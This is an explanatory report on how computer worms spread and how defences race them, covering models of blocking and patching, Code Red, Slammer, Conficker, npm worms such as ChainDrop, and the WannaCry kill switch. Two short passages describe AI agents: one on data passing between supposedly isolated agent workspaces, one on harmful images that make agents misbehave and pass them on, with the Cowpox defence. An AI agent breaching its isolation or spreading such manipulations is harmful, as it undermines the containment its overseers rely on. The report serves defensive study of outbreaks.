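Blocking a worm's traffic is quicker than repairing machines, because defenders can do it without understanding the flaw that the worm uses. Moore and colleagues simulated two ways of blocking a worm like Code Red, first on an ideal network where every machine takes part in the blocking. They counted a defence as fully effective if no more than 1% of vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours.

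The first method is a blacklist. Each time the system detects an infected machine, it makes all the others ignore traffic from its address. This works if the system reacts to each infection within 20 minutes. An infected machine infects about three others an hour, or one every 20 minutes on average, so a quicker reaction keeps R below 1.

The second method is a filter that recognises the worm's own code. It works even if defenders take up to two hours to react, six times as long as a blacklist allows, because the first detection protects everyone against every copy. A blacklist needs a new entry for each infected machine, so the work grows with the outbreak. The filter's advantage depends on all copies looking alike. If the worm disguised each copy differently, defenders might need a separate description for each one, and the filter would do no better than the blacklist.

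Defenders have less time to stop a faster worm. If each infected machine tries 100 addresses a second, ten times as many as in the Code Red simulation, defenders must react within three minutes to keep infections to 10% with a blacklist, or within 18 minutes with a filter. At 1,000 addresses a second, they have about two minutes even with a filter. Adding staff does not help much at these speeds, and Moore and colleagues conclude that detection and blocking have to be automatic.

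They then dropped the assumption that everyone takes part and used a map of the internet from the day of the Code Red outbreak. With filters at the edges of three-quarters of customer networks and a two-hour reaction time, the worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept infections below 5%, because so much traffic passes through those providers. Position also mattered more than numbers in another comparison, where filters at the 100 best-connected providers worked much better than filters at more than 5,000 customer networks, half of the total.

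Even small gaps in coverage can let fast worms spread. The top 100 providers cover 99.7% of the paths between networks and 98.9% of those between individual vulnerable machines. Even if they reacted in under a second, a worm that tried 100 addresses a second would still infect at least 18% of machines. On an open network, each copy of such a worm would find about 30 victims an hour. With one path in 100 open, it would still find one about every three hours, enough for the number of infected machines to double roughly ten times in a day.

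Automatic quarantine works well against fast worms because their behaviour is conspicuous, but a slower worm might escape detection (Ganesh, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2006, *Efficient quarantining of scanning worms*). A slower worm also gives people more time to find it by other means.

### When cases outrun the tracers

Contact tracing is a fixed defence that can stop growth as long as the tracers keep up with new cases. *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* (Contreras, Dehning and colleagues, 2021) models it for a country of 80 million people, using Germany as the example. Infected people belong either to a hidden group, who don't know they are infected and infect 1.8 others each, or to a traced group, who isolate and infect far fewer. Testing people with symptoms and tracing two-thirds of their contacts moves people from the hidden group to the traced group.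 If the tracers can handle any number of cases, this holds the outbreak steady.

Contreras and colleagues then limited how many newly detected cases the tracers can handle each day. They also added a shock in which 4,000 infected people enter the country undetected, most of them within a week, as might happen when holidaymakers return at the end of summer. If the limit is 718 cases a day, the outbreak settles down again. If it is only 470, cases exceed the limit, the tracers miss more contacts, those contacts infect more people, and the outbreak grows out of control.

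By the rule for fixed capacity, the larger service's 53% advantage should gain it about 0.6 of a doubling time. Here it determines whether there is a large outbreak. The rule applies when cases keep growing despite the defenders. If defenders can stop growth while they are keeping up with cases, adding a few more at the right moment can prevent a large outbreak, but adding the same number a month later may make little difference.

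The collapse can also happen without a sudden shock. In another simulation, people relax a little and the hidden group's R rises from 1.8 to 2.0, just above the 1.89 that the system can control. Cases rise slowly for about 100 days, then pass the tracing limit and rise sharply, although nobody has changed their behaviour since the first day. Repeated small shocks can also add up. The system copes with a single arrival of 3,331 infected people, but if that many arrive every six weeks, the second arrival overwhelms it, and if they arrive every three months, the third does. Contreras and colleagues advise keeping a safety margin below the limit because regaining control is hard.

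A sharp limit is a simplification. *A mathematical model to assess the effectiveness of test-trace-isolate-and-quarantine* (Heidecke, Fuhrmann and Barbarossa, 2024) instead assumes that testing and tracing become steadily less efficient as the workload rises. This seems closer to how an overworked office operates, and it means the safety margin starts shrinking well before the staff are fully occupied.

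More capacity also cannot always make up for poor work. In the simulations of *Containment of COVID-19*, when tracing and testing were less than 60% effective, new infections could grow exponentially however many tests were available. Contreras and colleagues estimate that, even with good tracing, the system can control an R of at most about 1.9. The original virus had an R of 3.3 when people behaved normally, so hygiene and distancing had to bring it down to about 1.9 or lower.

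If an attack disables defenders, the defence can shrink as the attack spreads. *Disease-induced resource constraints can trigger explosive epidemics* (Böttcher, Woolley-Meza and colleagues, 2015) models an infection that people can catch repeatedly, in which healthy people produce the resources for treating the sick. Suppose each patient would infect 0.3 people a day if everyone else were healthy, and treatment cures a tenth of patients a day, so that R is 3. With unlimited treatment, the infection settles at two-thirds of the population. The healthy third can sustain this treatment if one cure uses less than five healthy people produce in a day. If it uses more, resources eventually run out and fewer patients recover, until everyone is infected.

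The change at the critical cost is abrupt, and simulations on a real friendship network of 2,539 American school students showed the same jump. Even an infection with an R below 1 can persist in this model if enough people have it at the start and treatment is expensive. The model leaves out help from elsewhere, so it fits a worldwide outbreak, or one in an isolated region, better than other local outbreaks.

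### Uneven contacts

Most of these models assume that any infected person or machine is equally likely to meet any other. The formula 1 − 1/R depends on this assumption, as *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 with waning immunity in the UK population* points out. The formula also requires immunity to last. If immunity wears off, the infection can persist indefinitely. For the virus that causes COVID-19, estimates of R between 2.4 and 5.6 give an immunity threshold of 58 to 82%.

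The threshold can be lower when some people have many more contacts than others. An opinion article critical of lockdowns, *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, cites a model in which uneven contacts reduce it from 60% to 43% when R is 2.5. The people with the most contacts spread an infection most, but they also tend to catch it early and become immune. Vaccinating people at random does not have this advantage because it does not target those with the most contacts.

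But the same well-connected people or machines can make an outbreak much easier to start. The mathematician Jennifer Chayes studied such networks and told Science News that infections spread on them "like wildfire". She found that treating the contacts of infected members made an epidemic less likely, but eliminating the risk would take an absurd amount of vaccine or patching.

Defenders may not even know who is in contact with whom. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined systems for testing AI agents in which each agent is supposed to work separately. In one widely available system, the researchers could pass data between two agents' workspaces through a default network connection. An R calculated from the intended contacts would then be too low. They also point out that a low rate of spontaneous failures does not show how far one failure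 will spread. They tested only parts of this process and did not demonstrate a full outbreak among agents.

There is some evidence that the main results for growing defences still hold when contacts are uneven. In *Encounter-based worms*, Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy (2007) modelled a helpful worm that passes between mobile devices at close range, removes a harmful worm and patches the device. They first assumed that devices mix evenly, then used records of real encounters, which came in bursts and within separate groups. The general trends still held, and the most effective measures were having some devices immune beforehand and releasing the helpful worm early.

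### Patches and trust

The models of patching begin when the patch is ready. Shakkottai and Srikant justified this in 2006 by arguing that most worms used flaws that were already public, so a patch usually arrived while few machines were infected. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If the worm in their example spreads for two hours before the first ten machines get the patch, the 25 infected machines become about 900, and infections peak at around 50,000 instead of 1,800, even though the patch spreads twice as fast as the worm.

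Moore and colleagues studied blocking instead of patching because they thought a patch would usually take days to design and test. Even when a patch exists, many machines may not have it. *The Attack of the Clones*, a 2015 study of how quickly people update their software, found that a median of at most 14% of vulnerable machines had the patch when code to exploit a flaw appeared. If a worm uses a flaw that defenders have never seen, they can first share an alert. Vojnovic and Ganesh consider alerts that include proof of the danger, which a machine can check without trusting the sender.

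A growing defence needs this kind of check because anything that spreads quickly from machine to machine could also spread a worm quickly. In Shakkottai and Srikant's design, a machine can take the patch from a stranger, but it compares the file with a short digital fingerprint that the software's maker has sent out, so it needs to trust only the maker. But Moore and colleagues wrote in 2003 that automatic patching across hundreds of thousands of organisations would require trust and coordination that did not yet exist.

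A helpful worm enters machines without permission, but a harmful worm that arrives first can block it. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy include this case in their model. The helpful worm can then protect only machines that the harmful one has not reached, and it never removes the harmful worm from the rest.

*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that only a few AI agents in a group need to run. It is meant to stop an attack in which agents exchange images and a harmful image makes an agent misbehave and likely to pass the image on. An agent running Cowpox detects the image and makes a cure, a harmless version that other agents are even more likely to select and share. Unlike a patched machine, a cured agent can be infected again. Wu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the infection dies out in their model if the cure converts infected agents faster than the harmful image converts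 cured ones. An attacker could try to reverse this by making agents more likely to select the harmful image than the cure, but they report that Cowpox withstood attempts to adapt the attack in their experiments.

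## What measurements of real computer worms show

Researchers have timed the spread of several real worms closely enough to compare it with these models. In the four older cases below, a patch came out before the outbreak, but many machines did not have it, and most of the organised response began after the worm had spread widely.

### How researchers count infections

A worm that picks addresses at random also tries unused ones. Researchers can therefore watch large blocks of unused addresses, which hardly anyone has a good reason to contact, and count the machines that try. For *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown watched a block containing one in 256 of all internet addresses and two smaller blocks. They counted a machine as infected if it tried to reach at least two nonexistent web servers.

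This method counts addresses rather than machines. Internet providers often give a home computer a new address when it reconnects, so one machine can be counted several times. Between 2 and 16 August 2001, Code Red came from about two million addresses, but from only 143,000 in the busiest ten minutes. Shared addresses cause the opposite error, because all the infected machines in an office can be counted as one. Some worms also send more of their probes to nearby addresses. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw, sent only one probe in eight to a completely random address, so distant monitors detected less of it.

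Another method uses the web addresses that many worms contact for instructions. If researchers register such an address first, the infected machines connect to the researchers' server, known as a *sinkhole*. A sinkhole also detects machines that a random probe would miss, but researchers still have to estimate how many machines are behind each IP address. A year after the Conficker worm appeared, a count of about six million IP addresses led to estimates of five million to 13 million infected machines.

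### Code Red

The security company eEye disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's web server software on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of Code Red appeared on 12 July and spread slowly because every copy tried the same addresses in the same order. A version with properly random targets began spreading at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, peaking at more than 2,000 a minute. The patching model described earlier implies that the number of infected machines doubled every 23 minutes, while IT World Canada's *Slammer was fastest spreading worm yet* gives 37 minutes.

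Defenders barely slowed the worm that day. Moore and colleagues saw only a few of the first infected machines stop spreading it because someone had patched, restarted or disconnected them. Restarting a machine removed the worm, which existed only in memory, but another copy could reinfect the machine immediately. Many machines were infected while their owners were installing the patch.

The outbreak stopped because the author had programmed every copy to stop spreading at midnight UTC and flood the White House website instead. According to SpaceDaily, the site's webmaster heard about this in time and changed the server's numeric address, so the flood missed. One person could defeat an attack by hundreds of thousands of machines because they all targeted the same fixed address.

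The worm was due to start spreading again on 1 August, so owners had 12 days to prepare, and heavy news coverage reminded them. Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the previously infected machines each day and found that the number with the patch rose by only 1.5% a day in the last week of July. Across all 359,000 machines, that is at most about 5,400 a day. The model of fixed patch servers assumed that 14,000 machines were patched an hour during the outbreak, so some of the slowdown attributed to patching in that model may have had other causes, such as people switching off their machines.

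Code Red reached about 275,000 addresses on the first day of its return. Patching sped up only after that, and the share of surveyed machines with the patch rose from 32% to 64%. Owners could have patched in July, which would have prevented many of the new infections. By 14 August, 66% of the affected machines in Britain had the patch, compared with only 13% in China.

### Slammer

Slammer began spreading just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single network message. Each copy sent itself to random addresses without waiting for an answer, so it could spread as fast as the machine and its connection allowed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

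The worm infected at least 75,000 machines, and probably considerably more. Errors in its random number generator made the total hard to estimate. If the number of infected machines had kept doubling every 8.5 seconds, it would have grown from one to 75,000 in about two minutes and 20 seconds. The spread slowed when the worm's copies had used up much of the available network capacity. After about three minutes, they were sending some 55 million probes a second.

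In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues judged that the worm spread too quickly for people to respond effectively. Network operators later relieved the congestion by blocking the worm's traffic, but by then it had reached most of its victims. Slammer carried no destructive code. If it had erased each victim's disk on arrival, the filters would have come too late for most victims, however many operators had helped to install them.

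### Blaster and Welchia

Blaster appeared on 11 August 2003 and used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched less than four weeks earlier. It made many machines restart repeatedly, so their owners soon noticed that something was wrong. Its author had programmed it to flood one of Microsoft's update addresses from 16 August. Microsoft gave up that address, and the flood failed much as Code Red's had. Early counts of infected machines were in the hundreds of thousands, but Microsoft later estimated at least eight million, using data from its removal tool.

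A week after Blaster appeared, an unknown author released a second worm, Welchia, also called Nachi. It entered machines through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, and tried to download and install Microsoft's patch. Then it restarted the machine and looked for other machines to enter. Welchia was a growing defence like CRClean, except that its author released it.

Welchia disrupted some networks more than Blaster did. Its copies looked for targets by sending so many short test messages that they swamped the networks they were on. The worm disrupted Air Canada's check-in system and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. In September, it put the State Department's system for checking visa applicants out of action for about nine hours.

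The patch-race model leaves out such harms. Welchia also started a week after Blaster, which had already infected a great many machines, and it had patches for only some language versions of Windows. It is hard to tell how much Welchia helped, because owners were patching and cleaning machines at the same time. Blaster was still spreading a year later.

A growing defence could avoid much of this disruption if owners agreed to it beforehand and their machines knew which others to contact. The machines would not need to search for targets, and owners could decide when to restart them. But that requires the trust and coordination between organisations that researchers found lacking in 2003.

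### Conficker

Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, led to one of the largest joint efforts against a single worm. The fullest account is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security. It relies mainly on interviews with 15 members of the working group, who also reviewed the draft, so its assessment of the working group's success is largely their own.

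Microsoft had released a patch on 23 October, four weeks before the worm appeared. On 20 November, the research institute SRI was detecting about 3,000 infected machines an hour, little more than the usual background. The number began to rise at six in the evening and reached 115,000 by nine the next morning, doubling about every three hours. By late December, SRI estimated that 1 to 1.5 million machines had the worm. A second version then also spread through weak passwords and USB sticks, so people who had cleaned a machine could reinfect it by plugging in an infected stick.

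Conficker spread without help, but its author needed a way to send it new instructions. Older botnets usually relied on a few dozen fixed web addresses, which defenders had learned to block. Conficker instead calculated a new list of 250 addresses each day, and every infected machine tried to contact them. The author could calculate the same list, so he only had to register one of them and put his instructions there.

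Researchers who took the program apart could also calculate the lists, including those for future dates, and register the names before the author did. Registering the names did not let them command the machines, because he had protected his instructions with encryption.

The security company FireEye had already tried this kind of blocking in late 2008, against a botnet called Srizbi. It controlled the domain names for about two weeks, until it could no longer afford to register more, and the criminals then regained the botnet. Infected machines keep looking for instructions without anyone's help, so the defence lasts only as long as people keep registering names.

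At first a few researchers paid for Conficker's domain names and registered them by hand. In late January 2009, Microsoft asked the company that managed addresses ending in .biz for help. ICANN, which coordinates internet names worldwide, agreed to waive its fees. When the working group announced itself on 12 February, 12 weeks after the worm's release, it had registered every name the worm would use in the next ten days. The group needed few partners at this stage because Conficker used only eight address endings and three companies managed five of them. China agreed to block the names under its ending, .cn, sooner than the group had expected.

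The author responded with a new version, Conficker C. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 names a day under more than 100 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the registries that managed those endings to help. Some said they needed court orders to block names already in use, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Most still cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked all the names.

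Using so many names also had a disadvantage for the author. Each machine with version C would try only 500 of the 50,000 names, so if it chose them at random, the author could reach only about 1% of these machines that day through a single name the defenders missed. With the older versions, the author could use one missed name to reach every infected machine that was online, which is why the group's mistakes in March were so serious. Nearly a million machines moved to version C, some through names that the group had failed to register.

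Version C could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another. On 7 April, someone used this to install fake antivirus software and a program for sending spam. Blocking domain names could not prevent this, but it was the last update the defenders knew of when The Rendon Group wrote its report.

All but one of the members interviewed thought the group had at least partly succeeded in slowing the worm and preventing a major attack. The group had kept the worm's author from regaining control of most machines infected with the older versions. The report says that publicity may have scared him off, and that he did not seem to have tried his hardest. His goals remain unknown, so no one can say how much damage the group prevented.

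Cleaning infected machines went far worse, and some members called it an "absolute failure". A year after the worm's release, between 5 and 13 million machines still had the older versions. In May 2009, the security company Symantec estimated that Conficker was infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them for the second time. But version C declined from over a million addresses in April to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December.

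The group needed about 100 registries to cooperate to cut off the worm's author, but it would have had to reach millions of computer owners to clean up the worm. Many of them did not know their computers were infected. Some used pirated copies of Windows and were less likely to install updates, and Conficker C blocked websites that offered help.

Adding members did not always make the group more effective, either. Its mailing list grew from a small circle of acquaintances to at least 300 people by late March. By then the list was too large to use for major decisions, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. The group split into smaller teams, which most members considered an improvement, though the teams did not always keep each other informed.

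Most of the members were volunteers, and several described burnout. The report recommends hiring two or three people to track daily tasks. A few employees checking lists might have prevented the mistakes in March, although some members doubted it. The larger group was still needed to reach so many registries and share infection data.

### Shai-Hulud and its successors

Software registries are now a common route for worms. npm, a registry that GitHub runs, distributes packages of JavaScript code. Programmers build software on these packages, and one package may depend on many others. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) explains how a worm can spread through npm. When someone installs an infected package, its malicious code searches their computer for access tokens, which work like passwords. If it finds a token for publishing on npm, it can add itself to that person's packages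 and infect the people who install them.

GitHub learned of the first such worm, Shai-Hulud, on 14 September 2025. GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked new uploads that showed signs of the worm, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. A new version infected several hundred more packages in November.

The pace increased in 2026. VPNCentral's *Over 600 npm package versions hit in Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* reports 323 affected packages in a wave on 19 May. Pico's *323 npm Packages Compromised in 39 Minutes* traces all of them to one stolen account. In June, a worm called Miasma infected 32 packages within 72 seconds, according to CyberSensus' *Two Separate npm Attacks, One Very Bad Week for Developers*. Those packages also belonged to one publisher. These figures mainly show how fast a program can publish with one set of stolen credentials,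 and are weaker evidence of how fast it moves from victim to victim.

ChainDrop, a descendant of Shai-Hulud that appeared on 4 August 2026, is a better test because it spread between organisations. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 444 poisoned packages from more than a dozen organisations in under four hours. The number of packages doubled about every 25 minutes on average, roughly as fast as Code Red. The number of organisations doubled more slowly, about once an hour, because one set of stolen credentials could give access to dozens of packages.

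The attacker had taken over the GitHub account of the developer behind keyv, a popular package for storing data. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) reports that at 09:08 UTC, the hijacked account was used to post a warning not to publish anything until someone had investigated. The poisoned version of keyv still came out at 09:35.

Likhith's employer, StepSecurity, which sells protection against such attacks, reports that its scanner flagged the malicious releases within minutes. The first public alarm followed at 10:17, and npm began removing packages at 10:39, about an hour after the poisoned keyv appeared. ChainDrop poisoned most of its 444 packages at or after that time, because it already had other publishers' credentials. By 18:10, keyv and the other ten packages from the initial attack were back to safe versions, but poisoned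 versions from at least two of the later victims were still available.

These counts do not measure how many machines ran the worm. People download keyv about 154 million times a week, but the poisoned version was available for only about 100 minutes, or 1% of a week. If downloads were evenly spread, about 1.5 million happened in that time, and many would have been for older, clean versions. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw the worm running in ten separate environments. Even the package counts varied, as Likhith counted 2,212 poisoned versions, while the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) put the number at over 1,300.

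A central registry gives defenders an advantage they lacked against Code Red. When npm removes a poisoned package, nobody can install it from the registry, so a few employees can protect millions of users without access to their machines. But removal does not clean machines that already installed the package or revoke stolen credentials. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes companies that used their own poisoned packages internally and could start a new infection when they restored a clean system.

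Cleaning up after the worm has also become riskier. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) describes an October variant that deletes the victim's home directory if the victim cancels the stolen GitHub tokens. The victim must first remove the program that monitors the tokens. The usual advice is to cancel stolen credentials at once, so an inexperienced helper who follows it could trigger the deletion.

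Conficker-style blocking is also harder against ChainDrop. In September 2025, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* could still advise organisations to block connections to one web service, but ChainDrop looks up its control addresses in a record on the Ethereum blockchain, a public database run by many computers. If defenders seize one address, the attacker can enter another. Whether or not defenders seize its addresses, the worm can keep publishing itself with stolen npm tokens.

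Some of the defences against the first wave also had gaps. In 2025 GitHub urged projects to adopt trusted publishing, in which an automated build system releases a package without anyone having to store a long-lived token. ChainDrop's attacker controlled the developer's GitHub account, and so could release the first packages through this system with valid certificates of origin. The certificates correctly showed where the software came from, but could not show that the developer had approved it.

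GitHub has since tried to slow such worms down. Its automatic update tool now waits three days before it suggests an ordinary new release, and version 12 of npm stops packages from running code during installation unless the user allows it. The delay would have kept ChainDrop's first packages out of projects that relied on the tool, since npm replaced them the same day. The delay helps only if someone inspects new releases in the meantime, which the scanning companies already do. The restriction on installation code is easier to avoid. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) describes a worm from September that spread through both npm and PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python, and started when someone ran the infected code.

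The table compares the worms by how fast they spread and how long it took to organise a response on a large scale.

| Worm | Doubling time | Response time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | 23 to 37 minutes | Up to four weeks until most infected machines had the patch | 359,000 machines in 14 hours; first outbreak ended by a built-in stop |
| Slammer, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | Filters came after most infections | Over 90% of vulnerable machines in ten minutes |
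| Blaster, 2003 | Hours | One week until Welchia | Millions of machines; still spreading a year later |
| Conficker, 2008 | About three hours at first | 12 weeks until organised blocking | Author largely cut off; millions of machines still infected |
| ChainDrop, 2026 | About 25 minutes for packages, an hour for organisations | About one hour until the first removals | 444 packages; the first 11 restored the same day |

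## The WannaCry kill switch: luck or numbers?

On 12 May 2017, one researcher stopped the WannaCry worm by registering a web address, about six hours after it began spreading around the world. Some people conclude that extraordinary luck saved many victims, while others conclude that somebody will find an attack's weak point if enough people study it.

WannaCry encrypted files on Windows computers and demanded $300 to restore them. It got in through a flaw in Windows file sharing, using a leaked tool called EternalBlue that allegedly came from the US National Security Agency. Each infected machine attacked others on its own network and at random internet addresses, so the worm could spread without anyone opening an email.

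### Friday 12 May

Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, was supposed to have that week off. He described the day in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), published under his online name, MalwareTech. At about ten in the morning, when the worm had been spreading for about an hour, he checked a British platform where security staff share reports of attacks. He saw nothing unusual and went out to lunch.

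When Hutchins got home at about 2.30 p.m., the platform was full of reports from hospitals across the country. A fellow researcher known as Kafeine helped him get a copy of the worm. Hutchins ran it on a test machine, saw it try to contact an unregistered web address, and promptly registered the address. His employer's chief executive, Neino (2017), put the registration at about 10 a.m. US Eastern time (3 p.m. in Britain) in *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic*.

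Hutchins wanted the address to count infections, so he pointed it at a sinkhole, as researchers had done with Conficker's addresses. While the registration was taking effect, he ran the worm again, and it encrypted his test files and began trying to reach random machines. Seconds after the address went live, an analyst from another security team, Talos, asked him for the same sample and could not get it to do anything. Hutchins had no time to find out why, because the traffic was close to overloading his servers.

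At four o'clock NHS England, which runs the health service, declared a major incident. The kill switch address had been live for perhaps an hour by then, but nobody yet knew its effect.

At 6.23 Hutchins asked an employee to check whether the worm would switch to other addresses later. Five minutes afterwards the employee reported that registering the address had set off the ransomware and encrypted everyone's files. Kafeine then sent Hutchins a message that Darien Huss, an engineer at the American security company Proofpoint, had just posted. Huss had concluded that the registration had stopped the ransomware. Hutchins ran the worm again to check. It did nothing when his test machine could reach the address, but encrypted the files when he blocked the connection. By registering the address, he had stopped the outbreak more than three hours earlier without knowing it.

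The National Audit Office's report on the attack on the health service, *Investigation* (2017), dates the kill switch to the evening. That fits better with when researchers understood the switch than with when Hutchins registered the address.

### Why the worm had a switch

Every new copy of WannaCry began by trying to connect to this one address. The copy shut down if the connection succeeded, and otherwise went on to spread and encrypt files. Machines infected earlier could still attack others, but a new victim that could reach the address did not pass the worm on. R therefore fell to almost zero wherever the address was reachable.

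Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why it included the check. The group may have wanted a way to stop the worm if it got out of hand. Hutchins thinks the check was a clumsy attempt to hide from analysts, who usually run malicious software in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off test system. Some sandboxes answer requests for any web address, even one that does not exist. A program can therefore request a nonexistent address and, if it gets an answer, shut down to hide what it does. After Hutchins registered the address, WannaCry got an answer on ordinary computers around the world, as it would have in such a sandbox, and shut down.

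Mackenzie, in *WannaCry Aftershock*, a study for the security company Sophos, also considers this the more likely explanation. Grooten (2017), in the Virus Bulletin article *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, finds neither explanation satisfying, because malware authors know that researchers register such addresses quickly. There were also better methods. Necurs, another malicious program, requests five random addresses and shuts down only if all five give the same answer. Had WannaCry done the same, registering one address would not have stopped it.

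### What the switch spared

Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on 14 March, almost two months before the outbreak. NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking hospitals to install it. But the central health authorities had no formal way of checking whether hospitals had done so, according to the National Audit Office. NHS Digital had inspected 88 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and none had passed. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. A minority ran Windows XP, an unsupported version for which Microsoft released a patch only after the attack.

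WannaCry locked staff at 34 trusts out of their devices. Another 46 reported disruption, some because they had shut down their systems as a precaution when no central advice came. The worm also infected 595 GP practices. NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments, and it found at least 139 patients whose urgent referral for possible cancer had been cancelled. Five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients.

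According to the auditors, 21 more trusts were later found to have machines that had contacted the kill-switch address without locking anyone out. Some of these trusts may only have been investigating the worm. If all 21 had been infected, the switch kept the number of locked-out trusts at 34 instead of 55. Of the 34, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England. NHS England believes this is because the worm reached those regions earlier in the day.

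The switch also gave defenders time. By Sunday evening, 44% of GP practices had installed the necessary patches, and most practices were closed over the weekend. If the worm had kept spreading until Monday morning, many would have opened with vulnerable machines.

Estimates for the whole world are much rougher. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) estimated that the ransomware disrupted a few hundred thousand machines and that the worm reached two to three million more after the switch was on. A few weeks later, Neino told the US Congress that the worm might have affected one to two million machines before the switch was on. Both estimates come from the company that ran the sinkhole and depend on guesses about how many machines share an internet address. Neino also said that the sinkhole had blocked more than 60 million infection attempts in its first month, but that figure includes repeated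 attacks on the same machines.

### What the switch could not do

The switch could not decrypt anything. Victims whose files the worm had already encrypted had to restore them from backups or do without them.

The kill switch also failed to protect machines that could not reach the address. Many organisations send their web traffic through an intermediate server, called a proxy, which the worm did not use. Ullrich (2017), in *WannaCry/WannaCrypt Ransomware Summary*, advised them to make the address reachable without the proxy, or to set up an internal web server that answered in its place. He also warned against blocking the address. Blocking an address found in malicious software is normally sensible, and some firewall operators and internet providers did block this one. One reader of the summary reported that his provider had cut him off just because his browser had looked up the address.

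For the same reason, disconnecting from the internet could make things worse. Disconnecting kept the worm out of a clean network, but if a machine inside was already infected, the worm's copies could no longer reach the address and would keep encrypting files.

### Floods and altered copies

Hutchins had stopped the worm with a single registration, but his colleagues then had to keep the sinkhole running. If it had gone down, new copies of the worm would have started spreading and encrypting again. Attackers soon tried to take it down by flooding it with traffic from botnets built with Mirai, a program that hijacks devices such as web cameras. According to HackRead's *Hackers trying to bring back WannaCry attacks by DDoSing its KillSwitch*, the floods peaked at 20 gigabits per second. Extra staff and servers helped directly against these attacks. The Kryptos Logic team worked through the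 first night, and Cloudflare and Amazon were among the companies that offered backup.

Meanwhile, other people altered the worm. On Sunday 14 May, a researcher caught a copy that checked a different address and sent it to Matt Suiche. Suiche wrote in *WannaCry* (msuiche, 2017) that he found the new address in less than a minute and registered it immediately. About 10,000 machines in 76 countries soon contacted it. Ullrich's summary listed a third address the next day. Kryptos Logic thought someone with basic skills had edited the original file, and wondered why they had kept a kill switch at all.

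Also on 14 May, somebody uploaded a copy without a working switch to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malicious code. This copy could spread, but part of it was corrupt, so it could not encrypt anything. Suiche expected the attackers to correct the mistake, but later data show no sign that anyone did so on any significant scale. In the last three months of 2018, Sophos's software blocked WannaCry 5.1 million times, and Mackenzie found 12,481 different versions of the file. He obtained 2,725 of them, which accounted for almost 98% of the detections. All of these bypassed the switch and had the corrupt part. The most common version was the file uploaded on 14 May.

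These broken copies gave some protection against the original, which skips machines that already have WannaCry. But if the file of 14 May had been intact, a fully working worm would have been available two days after Hutchins's discovery, and the address he registered would not have stopped it. Patching would have been the main defence. So the good outcome depended on a second mistake by an attacker, which defenders did nothing to cause.

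The original worm has not disappeared either. Jamie Hankins, whom Mackenzie credits along with Hutchins for registering the address, said the switch prevented about 60 million attempts to encrypt files in June 2019 alone.

### Would someone else have found it?

Mackenzie's Sophos study calls the discovery a "lucky break", while a shorter Sophos summary calls the registration "a routine research procedure". Both can be right, because nobody could have counted on the worm containing a switch, but Hutchins found it by doing his normal job. He had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year, and registering this one triggered the switch even though he did not know what the address did.

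The address was also easy to find. Some people thought it suspicious that Hutchins was the first to find it, and scrapbird's *On why MalwareTech was the first to find the WannaCry killswitch* answers them with an ordinary analysis of the worm. The address appears in a list of the text in the worm's file, in a record of the worm's network traffic and in its main function. Grooten argues that someone "was always bound to register the domain" and that Hutchins merely got there first.

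Other evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Huss was examining the same code and understood the switch before Hutchins did, but his message already mentioned that someone had registered the address, so it does not show that he would have registered it himself that afternoon. Suiche's one-minute success came two days later, when every analyst knew what to look for. On the Friday itself, the address went unregistered for about six hours while hospitals were losing their computer systems and Kafeine, at least, could already get a copy of the worm. Someone else would very probably have registered it, but it is hard to say whether that would have taken ten minutes or another six hours.

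The case for numbers can be put as a formula. Suppose that n analysts study the worm independently, and each has a probability p of finding the switch on the first day. The probability that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Lohn's formula for repeated break-in attempts has the same form, but here the defenders need to succeed only once. If p, each analyst's chance of success, is 1%, ten analysts have about a 10% chance between them, and 300 have about 95%. If there is no switch, p is zero, and the combined chance is zero for any number of analysts.

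The formula assumes that analysts succeed or fail independently of one another. But analysts who trained on the same courses and use the same tools tend to miss the same things. Suppose that half of all possible switches are of a kind that no analyst would think to look for, and that each analyst has a 2% chance of finding one of the other kind. Each analyst's overall chance is still 1%, but the group's chance can't exceed 50%, however many analysts look.

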